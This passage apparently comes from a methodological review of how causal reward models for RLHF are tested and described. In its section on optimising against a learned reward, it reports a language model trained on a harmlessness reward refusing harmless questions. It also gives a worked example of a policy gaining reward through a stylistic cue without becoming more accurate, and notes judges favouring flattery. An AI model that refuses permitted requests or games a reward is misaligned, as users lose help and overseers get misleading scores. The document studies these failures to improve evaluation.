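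Later work has found similar gaps in language models. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a standard reward model and one with an information penalty but no split had similar held-out accuracy on mathematics (67.9% and 66.1%), but language models trained against them got 67.8% and 48.0% of final answers right. The second language model often stopped before giving an answer in the required format. Better prediction doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward-learning methods tested on 12 simulated control tasks differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed similarly.

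A public benchmark may contain shortcuts of its own. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for simple cues that predict the labels. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, so a model could do well on many of those examples by rewarding apologies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that benchmark accuracy can mislead because, in training, the reward model scores only the outputs of the language model being trained.

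Testing the causal and non-causal parts separately adds little, since a causal part that contains only length can predict the labels nearly as well as one that contains accuracy. If the non-causal part predicts nothing, that may also show only that the training penalty worked.

### Weakening or reversing a correlation

A more informative test set breaks a correlation that held in training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) built one from restaurant reviews. The training data contained only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, and the test set consisted of 4,279 reviews that break this pattern.

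The size of the change in correlation matters a lot. Suppose that, in the factored model's dialogue test with its planted phrase, one reward model picks the response with the phrase whenever only one has it, and is otherwise right 70% of the time. A second reward model ignores the phrase and is right 70% of the time in all cases. If the phrase appears independently in the two responses, the models' accuracies are as follows.

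| Preferred and rejected responses with the phrase | Model that follows the phrase | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, as in training | 86% | 70% |
| 30% and 30%, correlation removed | 62% | 70% |
| 20% and 80%, correlation reversed | 26% | 70% |

The published test used the middle row. The standard reward model scored 59.2%, about what we would expect if it relied on the phrase whenever possible. The factored model scored 70.6%, and two methods that were given the phrase to suppress in advance scored 66.7% and 67.1%. A reversed test would have made weaker reliance on the phrase easier to detect.

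Developers should choose test pairs by their responses, not their labels. Suppose labellers like length, and the longer of two equally accurate answers wins 73% of the time. If a test set kept only the 27% of these pairs that the shorter answer won, a reward model with exactly the right weights would get all of them wrong. Kim and colleagues' test has this weakness because it uses Chatbot Arena comparisons that a clearly shorter answer won. A better test would select pairs in which independent raters find the shorter answer more accurate, and keep them whichever answer the labellers preferred.

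### Editing a known cause

The factored model's developers also edited a factor that should change the reward. In mathematics, they replaced only the final answer in a solution. They made 100 edits in each direction on each of seven datasets. The table shows the average change in reward and how often the reward moved in the expected direction.

| Reward model | Correct to wrong: change | Correct to wrong: reward fell | Wrong to correct: change | Wrong to correct: reward rose |
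|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.48 | 65.0% | +0.51 | 63.7% |
| Goal-conditioned | −0.62 | 70.1% | +0.63 | 70.9% |
| Information penalty, no split | −0.25 | 29.1% | +0.26 | 27.6% |
| Factored | −0.76 | 86.1% | +0.77 | 86.6% |

The percentages are easier to compare than the changes, because reward models can use different scales. With 700 edits in each direction, the factored model's lead of about 21 points over the standard model is far larger than sampling error.

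The model may instead be responding to a mismatch between the working and the answer. If the working leads to 12 and the edited answer is 15, the reward could fall because the two are inconsistent, even if the model can't detect that 15 is wrong.

The edits in the other direction help separate these explanations. Let a be the reward for a correct final answer and c the reward for an answer that agrees with the working. Making the final answer of a correct solution wrong changes the reward by −a − c. If a wrong answer followed from wrong working, correcting only the answer creates a mismatch and changes the reward by +a − c. Setting these changes equal to −0.76 and +0.77 gives a = 0.765 and c = −0.005, so agreement with the working has almost no effect on the reward.

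Some of the wrong solutions may have had sound working and a slip in the last line, so correcting them would remove a mismatch. But even if half were like this, c would be only −0.01. The mismatch explanation holds only if nearly all the wrong solutions were like this, or if the two effects don't simply add. An experiment could check this directly by combining right and wrong working with right and wrong answers.

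The test supports the claim that the factored reward responds to correctness. It is weaker evidence for the split, because the published results cover only the reward. A direct test would also measure how far each part of the representation moves when the answer changes. The causal part should shift, while the non-causal part should stay roughly the same. The test also doesn't address human preferences, because the mathematics labels came from checking solutions against known answers.

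### Editing a known non-cause

Adding filler to a response, or a stock phrase that labellers never saw, should leave the reward unchanged. The average change can hide a problem, because it is zero if filler raises the reward by 1 for half the responses and lowers it by 1 for the rest. Moya and colleagues avoid this by squaring the reward difference within each edited pair before averaging, which gives 1 in this example. They use a fixed set of pairs that they keep out of training. Almost any edit changes the reward a little, so developers also need a baseline, such as the same measure for light paraphrases.

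Researchers should check with people that the factor does not cause their preferences. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 independent comparisons.

If the reward changes, a flaw in the edit may be the cause, and double rewriting, as in RATE, can remove some of that error. If the reward doesn't change, the result applies only to edits of the size tested, since adding 500 words may change the reward even if adding 50 doesn't.

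### Retraining from other seeds

Developers can test whether the data and method determine the split by training several copies with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They can then measure how well one copy's causal part predicts another's. If length is in the causal part of one copy but not another, the data and method together don't determine the split.

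*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) shows why this comparison needs a control. The method learns factors from data collected in several environments. Across the 45 pairs of runs from ten seeds on a set of real measurements, agreement between matched factors averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was still 0.66 when the method treated all the data as one environment and 0.60 when the environment labels were shuffled, so much of it didn't depend on the environments that were supposed to identify the factors.

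Two runs can also give a factor similar values but differ in what changing it does. In image experiments in *From Core to Detail* (2026), about six factors had squared correlations of at least 0.95 across seeds. But when the researchers changed one factor and held the others fixed, the images from different runs changed in different directions, with similarities as low as 0.54 for one method. Comparing the effects of changes matters more than comparing values if developers plan to use the split for edits.

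Every run may make the same mistake, so even full agreement doesn't show that a split is correct. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, then turned each into five reward models. On each of two preference tasks, the 25 reward models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often and overrated the same responses. Some errors appeared whatever the seed, including overrating long answers that didn't address the question.

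Retraining should therefore also vary the base model, the pretrained language model from which the reward model starts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion. More preference data narrowed the gap, but for one type of reward model it was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons. If developers change only the seed, this kind of bias will look like a stable finding.

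### Planting a factor

Developers can test a split for correctness as well as stability by planting a factor whose effect they know. For example, they can generate the labels from a formula, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did with UltraFeedback responses. If the formula rewards accuracy and ignores length, length should end up in the non-causal part.

Planting the same factor in two datasets helps test a learned split. In the first dataset, a stock phrase helps cause the simulated labels. In the second, the developers add the phrase after the labels are final, so that it has the same correlation with them. A method that always discards the phrase passes only on the second dataset. If the two datasets have identical distributions, no method can pass on both, so each must also include whatever extra information the method relies on, such as several environments or edited pairs.

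A learned split can score well even when it hasn't separated the true factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested common measures of recovery on representations they had built by hand, so they knew which ones were good. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned number with a true factor and averages the correlations, reached 0.97 for representations that mixed the factors together.

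A learned number can correlate strongly with one true factor even when it mixes two. Suppose it is the sum of accuracy and length, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between accuracy and length is r, the sum's correlation with accuracy is √((1 + r)/2). This is 0.71 when the factors are independent, but 0.97 when r is 0.9. When the factors are strongly correlated, then, a near-perfect score is weak evidence that the method separated them. Regressing the learned number on both true factors would reveal the mixture, because both would get the same weight.

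Large representations can also score well by chance. Joshi and colleagues show that when the learned values are random numbers unrelated to the factors, the expected score grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of learned values and n is the number of samples. The factored model's non-causal part has 512 values, so on 100 responses the best match for a planted factor would have a correlation of about 0.35 by chance. On another common measure, a representation that had lost nine of ten factors got a perfect score. R² was less distorted by correlated factors and random matches, but it also failed to detect some omissions.

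### Causal representation methods on a real system

Synthetic tests often use data that satisfy the method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical system with known factors, a small tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and light sensors. The researchers set five factors, which were the brightness of red, green and blue and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained on the true values could recover all five from the images, so the images contained enough information to identify them.

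They tested three methods that have to find the factors without seeing their true values.

- The first uses an intervention on each factor. Its mean correlation with the true factors was 0.89 on images from a simulator of the tunnel but 0.29 on real ones. On the real images, it also returned a very different causal graph for each of five seeds.
- The second looks for what several views of the same scene have in common. It recovered the colours from the images and light sensors. It didn't recover the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, although the angle sensors measure them almost perfectly.
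- The third uses sequences in which the researchers recorded every intervention. The average R² between the true factors and the numbers meant to represent them was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the first failure to noise in the real images, which the method's assumptions exclude. They couldn't fully explain the other two, and a different network design or more data might have helped. They point out that only failure on their test is informative, because success in such a simple system wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. None of the three methods learns from preference labels, so the results don't refute any particular reward model. But the methods failed even though the relation between five inputs and a photograph is much simpler than that between a response's properties and its wording, so a proof of identifiability is weak evidence that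 a method will work on text.

### Optimising against the learned reward

The last test uses the reward for its intended purpose. Developers train a language model against it or, using less compute, generate 16 answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. People then compare the results with answers from before optimisation. This can expose flaws that nobody thought to test for, because optimisation produces more of whatever raises the score.

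*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found such a flaw in a reward for harmlessness. Language models trained heavily on it refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward favoured these refusals, but a second reward model not used in training penalised them. A second reward model can help reveal problems, but it can share the first one's errors.

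*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that fixing one bias can strengthen another. The researchers trained a small language model with a penalty for each extra token. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

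Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The difference may appear only in the language model's answers after training. They found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to confirm a real fix. They recommend testing with at least two starting language models and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness after optimisation.

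The factored reward model did well on a version of this test. In mathematics, its reward and the share of correct answers rose together during training, while for the other reward models the two diverged. In dialogue, a language model judge preferred answers from the model trained with the factored reward 54.8% of the time and answers from the model trained with the standard reward 12.1% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Two other language model judges gave similar results, but no people judged the answers. Human judgments would be useful because the language model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favored flattery much more than people did.

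Human judges may also share the original labellers' habits, such as picking long answers when tired. A separate group should therefore check the answers for accuracy, with enough time to do so.

### A wrong split that passes the first four tests

Suppose a developer collects comparisons between a strong language model and a weak one. The strong model's answer is always one point more accurate, and it always has a recognisable style of phrasing. Labellers care only about accuracy, so the true reward is A. The strong model's answers are usually longer, but it wrote some under instructions to be brief, and the method correctly puts length in the non-causal part. Style is easier to detect than accuracy, however, so the method puts both in the causal part and learns the reward

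0.3·A + 0.7·H,

where H is 1 for answers in the strong model's style and 0 for others.

| Comparison | How often people pick the first answer | What the learned reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answer against the weak model's | 73% | 73% |
| The same, with the strong model's answer shorter | 73% | 73% |
| An answer against a copy that is one point less accurate | 73% | 57% |
| An answer against a padded copy | 50% | 50% |
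| A plain answer against a stylish one that is a point less accurate | 73% | 40% |

The first four rows correspond to the first four tests. The split passes the third because the reward falls every time the developer makes an answer less accurate. Comparing the size of the fall with people's choices would have cast doubt on the split, since the learned reward predicts 57% rather than the 73% found in those choices. A test that checks only the direction of the change, as the answer edits do, would miss this gap. Retraining with other seeds may not reveal the problem either, because style is easy to detect in every run.

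The fifth row shows the error, but a developer could realistically fail to think of separating style from accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how reward models' scores vary with how typical an answer is of a particular language model's writing. By a rough measure, typicality explained about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers on average, but 4% to 16% for some reward models.

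Optimising a language model against the learned reward would exploit the flaw even if nobody had identified it. A model that adopts the strong model's style gains 0.7 in reward without becoming more accurate. The learned reward predicts that people will prefer the model's new answers to its old ones 67% of the time, but they would do so only 50% of the time.

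## Deciding whether the word "causal" is earned

A learned split can pass its tests and still be described wrongly. For example, "the model found helpfulness" combines the claim that a method recovered a factor with the claim that this factor is helpfulness. Identifiability theorems address only the first claim.

### Recovering a factor and naming it

Suppose a method recovers accuracy (a) and completeness (c) as a block. Block identifiability allows it to return a and c, a + c and a − c, or any other pair of numbers that determines both. Someone who reads the responses with a high a + c might call that number "helpfulness", and might call a − c "caution" because it is high for accurate answers that leave a lot out. Another training run could return different numbers, and people might name them differently, but the theorem would hold for both runs.

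Editing responses can test whether a number measures what its name says. If it measures accuracy alone, adding a factual error to a response should lower it, but deleting a relevant point should not. Both edits would lower a + c.

Some reward models come with named parts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal activations. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each text activates at most 192 of 65,536 features. The reward is

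r = Σ zᵢ·wᵢ,

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its learned weight. GPT-4o then reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The team sorts the described features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences.

The formula justifies a causal claim about the score, because setting a feature's weight to zero changes the reward by exactly −zᵢ·wᵢ. Zhang and colleagues also changed the weights of some safety-related features, which shifted the scores on a target dataset but barely changed them on the original one. But these interventions don't show which property of a text activates a feature.

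GPT-4o's description of one feature became "Calculations and programming". The paper shows three example texts for this feature. Two are mathematical solutions that end with a boxed final answer, and the third is a sentence recommending a way to organise code. "Technical answers that end with a conclusion" would fit these texts equally well. To distinguish between the two descriptions, someone could delete the conclusion from a calculation and check whether the feature stays active.

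### Discovery scores and real interventions

A feature's correlation with an outcome is also a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on ordinary language models, with the probability of a particular answer as the outcome. They compared two ways to predict the effect of changing a feature. One is a probe, a linear regression of the outcome on the feature's activation across many prompts. The other uses the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes:

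effect ≈ E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)],

where H is the list of activations, F(H) is the output, ∇F(H) is the gradient and Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to the activations.

They prove that observation alone generally can't determine this effect. Let ζ be a direction in which the activations never vary across the observed prompts, and let h be the activations for one of those prompts. The functions F(H) and F(H) + ζ·(H − h) give the same output for every observed prompt, but they predict different effects if the intervention moves the activations partly along ζ. Every correlation, significance test and probe coefficient has this limit. The same problem arises in comparison data when accuracy and length always differ together.

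The experiments covered four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder. The median ratio of the probe's coefficient to the gradient-based effect ranged from tens to hundreds. When switching off a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. Some of the probe's misses may be predictions of no change, because it read each feature only at the last position in the prompt.

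In one example, a version of Google's Gemma 2 gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method ranked one feature first for this task, but switching it off barely changed the probability. Switching off the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also analysed the prompts in groups of at most eleven. The activations within such a group can vary in at most ten directions, so almost any intervention goes outside the observed range.

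Developers can also calculate a reward model's gradients, so they don't have to rely on correlations for claims about what causes its scores. To make claims about what causes human labels, they still have to change the responses and show people the changed versions.

### Nineteen labelled scores

In other reward models, the names come from the training data. ArmoRM has 19 labelled outputs, or heads, for properties such as helpfulness and verbosity, which a second network weights and adds up. One audit measured how often each head gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each response on several properties.

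These counts exaggerate the difference between the datasets, because a head needed 65% to pass on HH-RLHF, while the verbosity head passed on HelpSteer2 with 57.8%. Three heads failed on HH-RLHF with scores between 57% and 61%, which are clearly above chance for 800 pairs.

Agreement with preferences also doesn't show whether a head's name is accurate. A head that measured verbosity perfectly would agree with people less than 50% of the time on data where they usually preferred the terser answer. The audit had a better test, which used pairs of HelpSteer2 responses that people rated very differently on one property and similarly on the others. The verbosity head scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of its pairs, so its name fits, even though it agreed with people's preferences on HH-RLHF only 39% of the time. The helpfulness head scored the more helpful response higher in only 67%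 of its pairs, which is weaker support for its name.

### Specifying the change

Even a well-named factor may not have a single effect. The answer to "Does water kill?", the title of a 2016 paper by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, depends on whether someone drinks a glass of water or falls into a lake. There is no effect to estimate until the question specifies the change. Reber and colleagues, citing Hernán, say that some ambiguity about interventions is unavoidable.

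"More helpful" may also mean different things to different editors. Reber and colleagues compare the instruction "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a longer one that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The shorter instruction leaves the editor to decide what helpfulness means.

Suppose labellers like completeness and mildly like length, so the reward is C + 0.2·L, where C is completeness in points and L is length in hundreds of words. The labellers compare each edited answer with the original.

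| Way of making the answer "more helpful" | Change in C | Change in L | Reward difference | Edited version wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 words of relevant detail | +1 | +2 | +1.4 | 80% |
| Cut 200 words of filler | 0 | −2 | −0.4 | 40% |

Adding 200 words of relevant detail to an answer might raise its win rate from 50% to 80%, while another edit lowers it to 40%, even though many people would say that both edits make the answer more helpful. If an editing model made each edit half the time, the average win rate would be 60%. That figure describes neither edit, and it could change if the developer switched to another editing model. Someone else could check the claim that adding 200 words of relevant detail raises the win rate from 50% to 80%, because it specifies the edit.

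### Matching the sentence to the evidence

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence can justify, with invented numbers, and the assumption behind it.

| Evidence | Strongest fair sentence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | "The model predicts these labellers' choices on pairs like those in training." | New pairs and labellers come from the same sources. |
| Adjustment for measured factors | "Among equally accurate responses, longer ones win more often. If we have left out nothing important, length is a cause." | The accuracy scores are reliable, no unmeasured factor or confounder matters, and there is overlap. |
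| Stability across named environments | "Accuracy predicts the label in the same way for source models A, B and C, and length doesn't. If the labelling stayed the same, accuracy is a cause." | No hidden variable affects both the factors and the label, and the environments differ enough to rule out other explanations. |
| Randomised factor, people choose | "Adding 200 words of examples raises the win rate by five points for these labellers and prompts." | The versions differ only in the examples, and earlier pairs don't affect later choices. |
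| Edited pairs, people choose | "Rewriting answers under this instruction to make them longer raises the win rate by five points." | Crediting length itself requires that the edits change nothing else that matters to people, or that the errors cancel. |
| Edited pairs, a model scores them | "Rewriting answers under this instruction raises this reward model's score by 0.3." | Crediting length requires the same assumption, applied to the model. The result does not extend to people. |

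The last three kinds of evidence come from interventions, so "causal" is a fair word for the effects of what the researchers changed. Adjustment and comparisons between environments can justify the word only if the author states the condition the claim depends on, because the data alone can't support an unconditional claim.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't justify the word "causal", even when more data improves the reward. In one of Tien and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot learned to run. Its learned reward went badly wrong only with the smallest dataset, but held-out accuracy was high even then, so accuracy didn't reveal the problem. The researchers attribute the improvement with more data to the true reward being simple. It depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model could observe directly. Preferences between chatbot responses probably have more causes, and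 a reward model has to infer most of them from the text.

### Four published claims

The table compares the wording of four claims with wording that their evidence supports.

| Method | Wording used | Wording supported |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | It isolates variables "that capture true human preferences". | Its reward model relied less than an ordinary one on a planted phrase and a planted concept. |
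| Factored model (CausalRM) | It learns "causal factors that are sufficient for reward prediction". | Its reward responded more than other models' rewards to the final answer in mathematics, and less to length and a planted phrase. |
| Crome | It uses "causal rubrics" that a language model identifies. | Training on edits to attributes that a language model chose, together with tie pairs, improved average benchmark accuracy. |
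| RATE | Length bias may be "mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations". | GPT-4o's longer rewrites raised reward model scores less than a comparison of ordinary long and short responses would suggest. |

Ng and colleagues would probably reply that they define CARD's "bias-free" factors narrowly, as the largest set of factors independent of the bias marker. This is a good defence of "bias-free", but not of "true human preferences", because preferences are not part of the definition.

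They also say that CARD's representation would stay the same if someone intervened on the marker. Their causal graph has an arrow from the marker to the unwanted factors, which is reasonable for a phrase that researchers insert at random. But the finished text determines word count, so changing the count means rewriting the text, and the effect on the representation may depend on whether the rewrite adds filler or detail.

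*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* argues that its theorem provides a theoretical basis for the factored model and that its tests show the intended pattern, with more sensitivity to changes that should matter and less to those that shouldn't. But the training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and the pattern is weak evidence about people's choices. The tests edited a known cause only in mathematics, where the labels didn't come from people's preferences. The dialogue test used a planted phrase, which is only one of the things that didn't cause people's labels. A factor can also be "sufficient for reward prediction" without being causal, if it always occurs with the cause.

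Srivastava and colleagues can defend Crome by citing their results with a weaker language model, Gemma 3 27B, supplying the attributes and edits. Crome still averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 80.6% for an ordinary reward model. But the second list of attributes also came from a language model, and two models can produce similar lists of what makes a good answer even if neither list identifies what influenced the labellers. The attribute edits also don't explain all of the gains, since every version of Crome with added neutral (tie) pairs did better than the version without them.

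They could also reply that the method assumes access to the right attributes. That assumption is legitimate, and "attributes that we assume to be causal" would state it accurately.

RATE has the strongest claim to the word "causal". Its rewrites are interventions on the text, and under two assumptions about edit errors it estimates their average effect on the score. Reber and colleagues were careful to write that length bias "may" be an artefact, to limit the claim to reward models, and to say that their theorem shows only that the approach is not vacuous. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a language model trained with that reward model. But "length" here means GPT-4o's way of lengthening an answer, and an effect of length on the score is a "bias" only if people or developers don't want it, which RATE doesn't measure.

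### When to withdraw the word

Some problems make "causal" the wrong word however well the model performs.

- There is no overlap. If accuracy and length always differ together, an author can say only that responses with more of both win more often.
- All the labellers share a bias. The bias does cause the labels, but an author should call the recovered factors "shared by these labellers" and not "the true causes of quality".
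- A language model supplied the list of factors. "Attributes that Gemini listed" is accurate. To justify calling them causes of the labels, the developers would need to have people judge pairs that differ in each attribute.
- Nobody has specified the change. "Helpfulness causes people to prefer a response" should give way to a sentence that names the edit, the labellers and the prompts. If the authors can't say what they changed, they should report a correlation.
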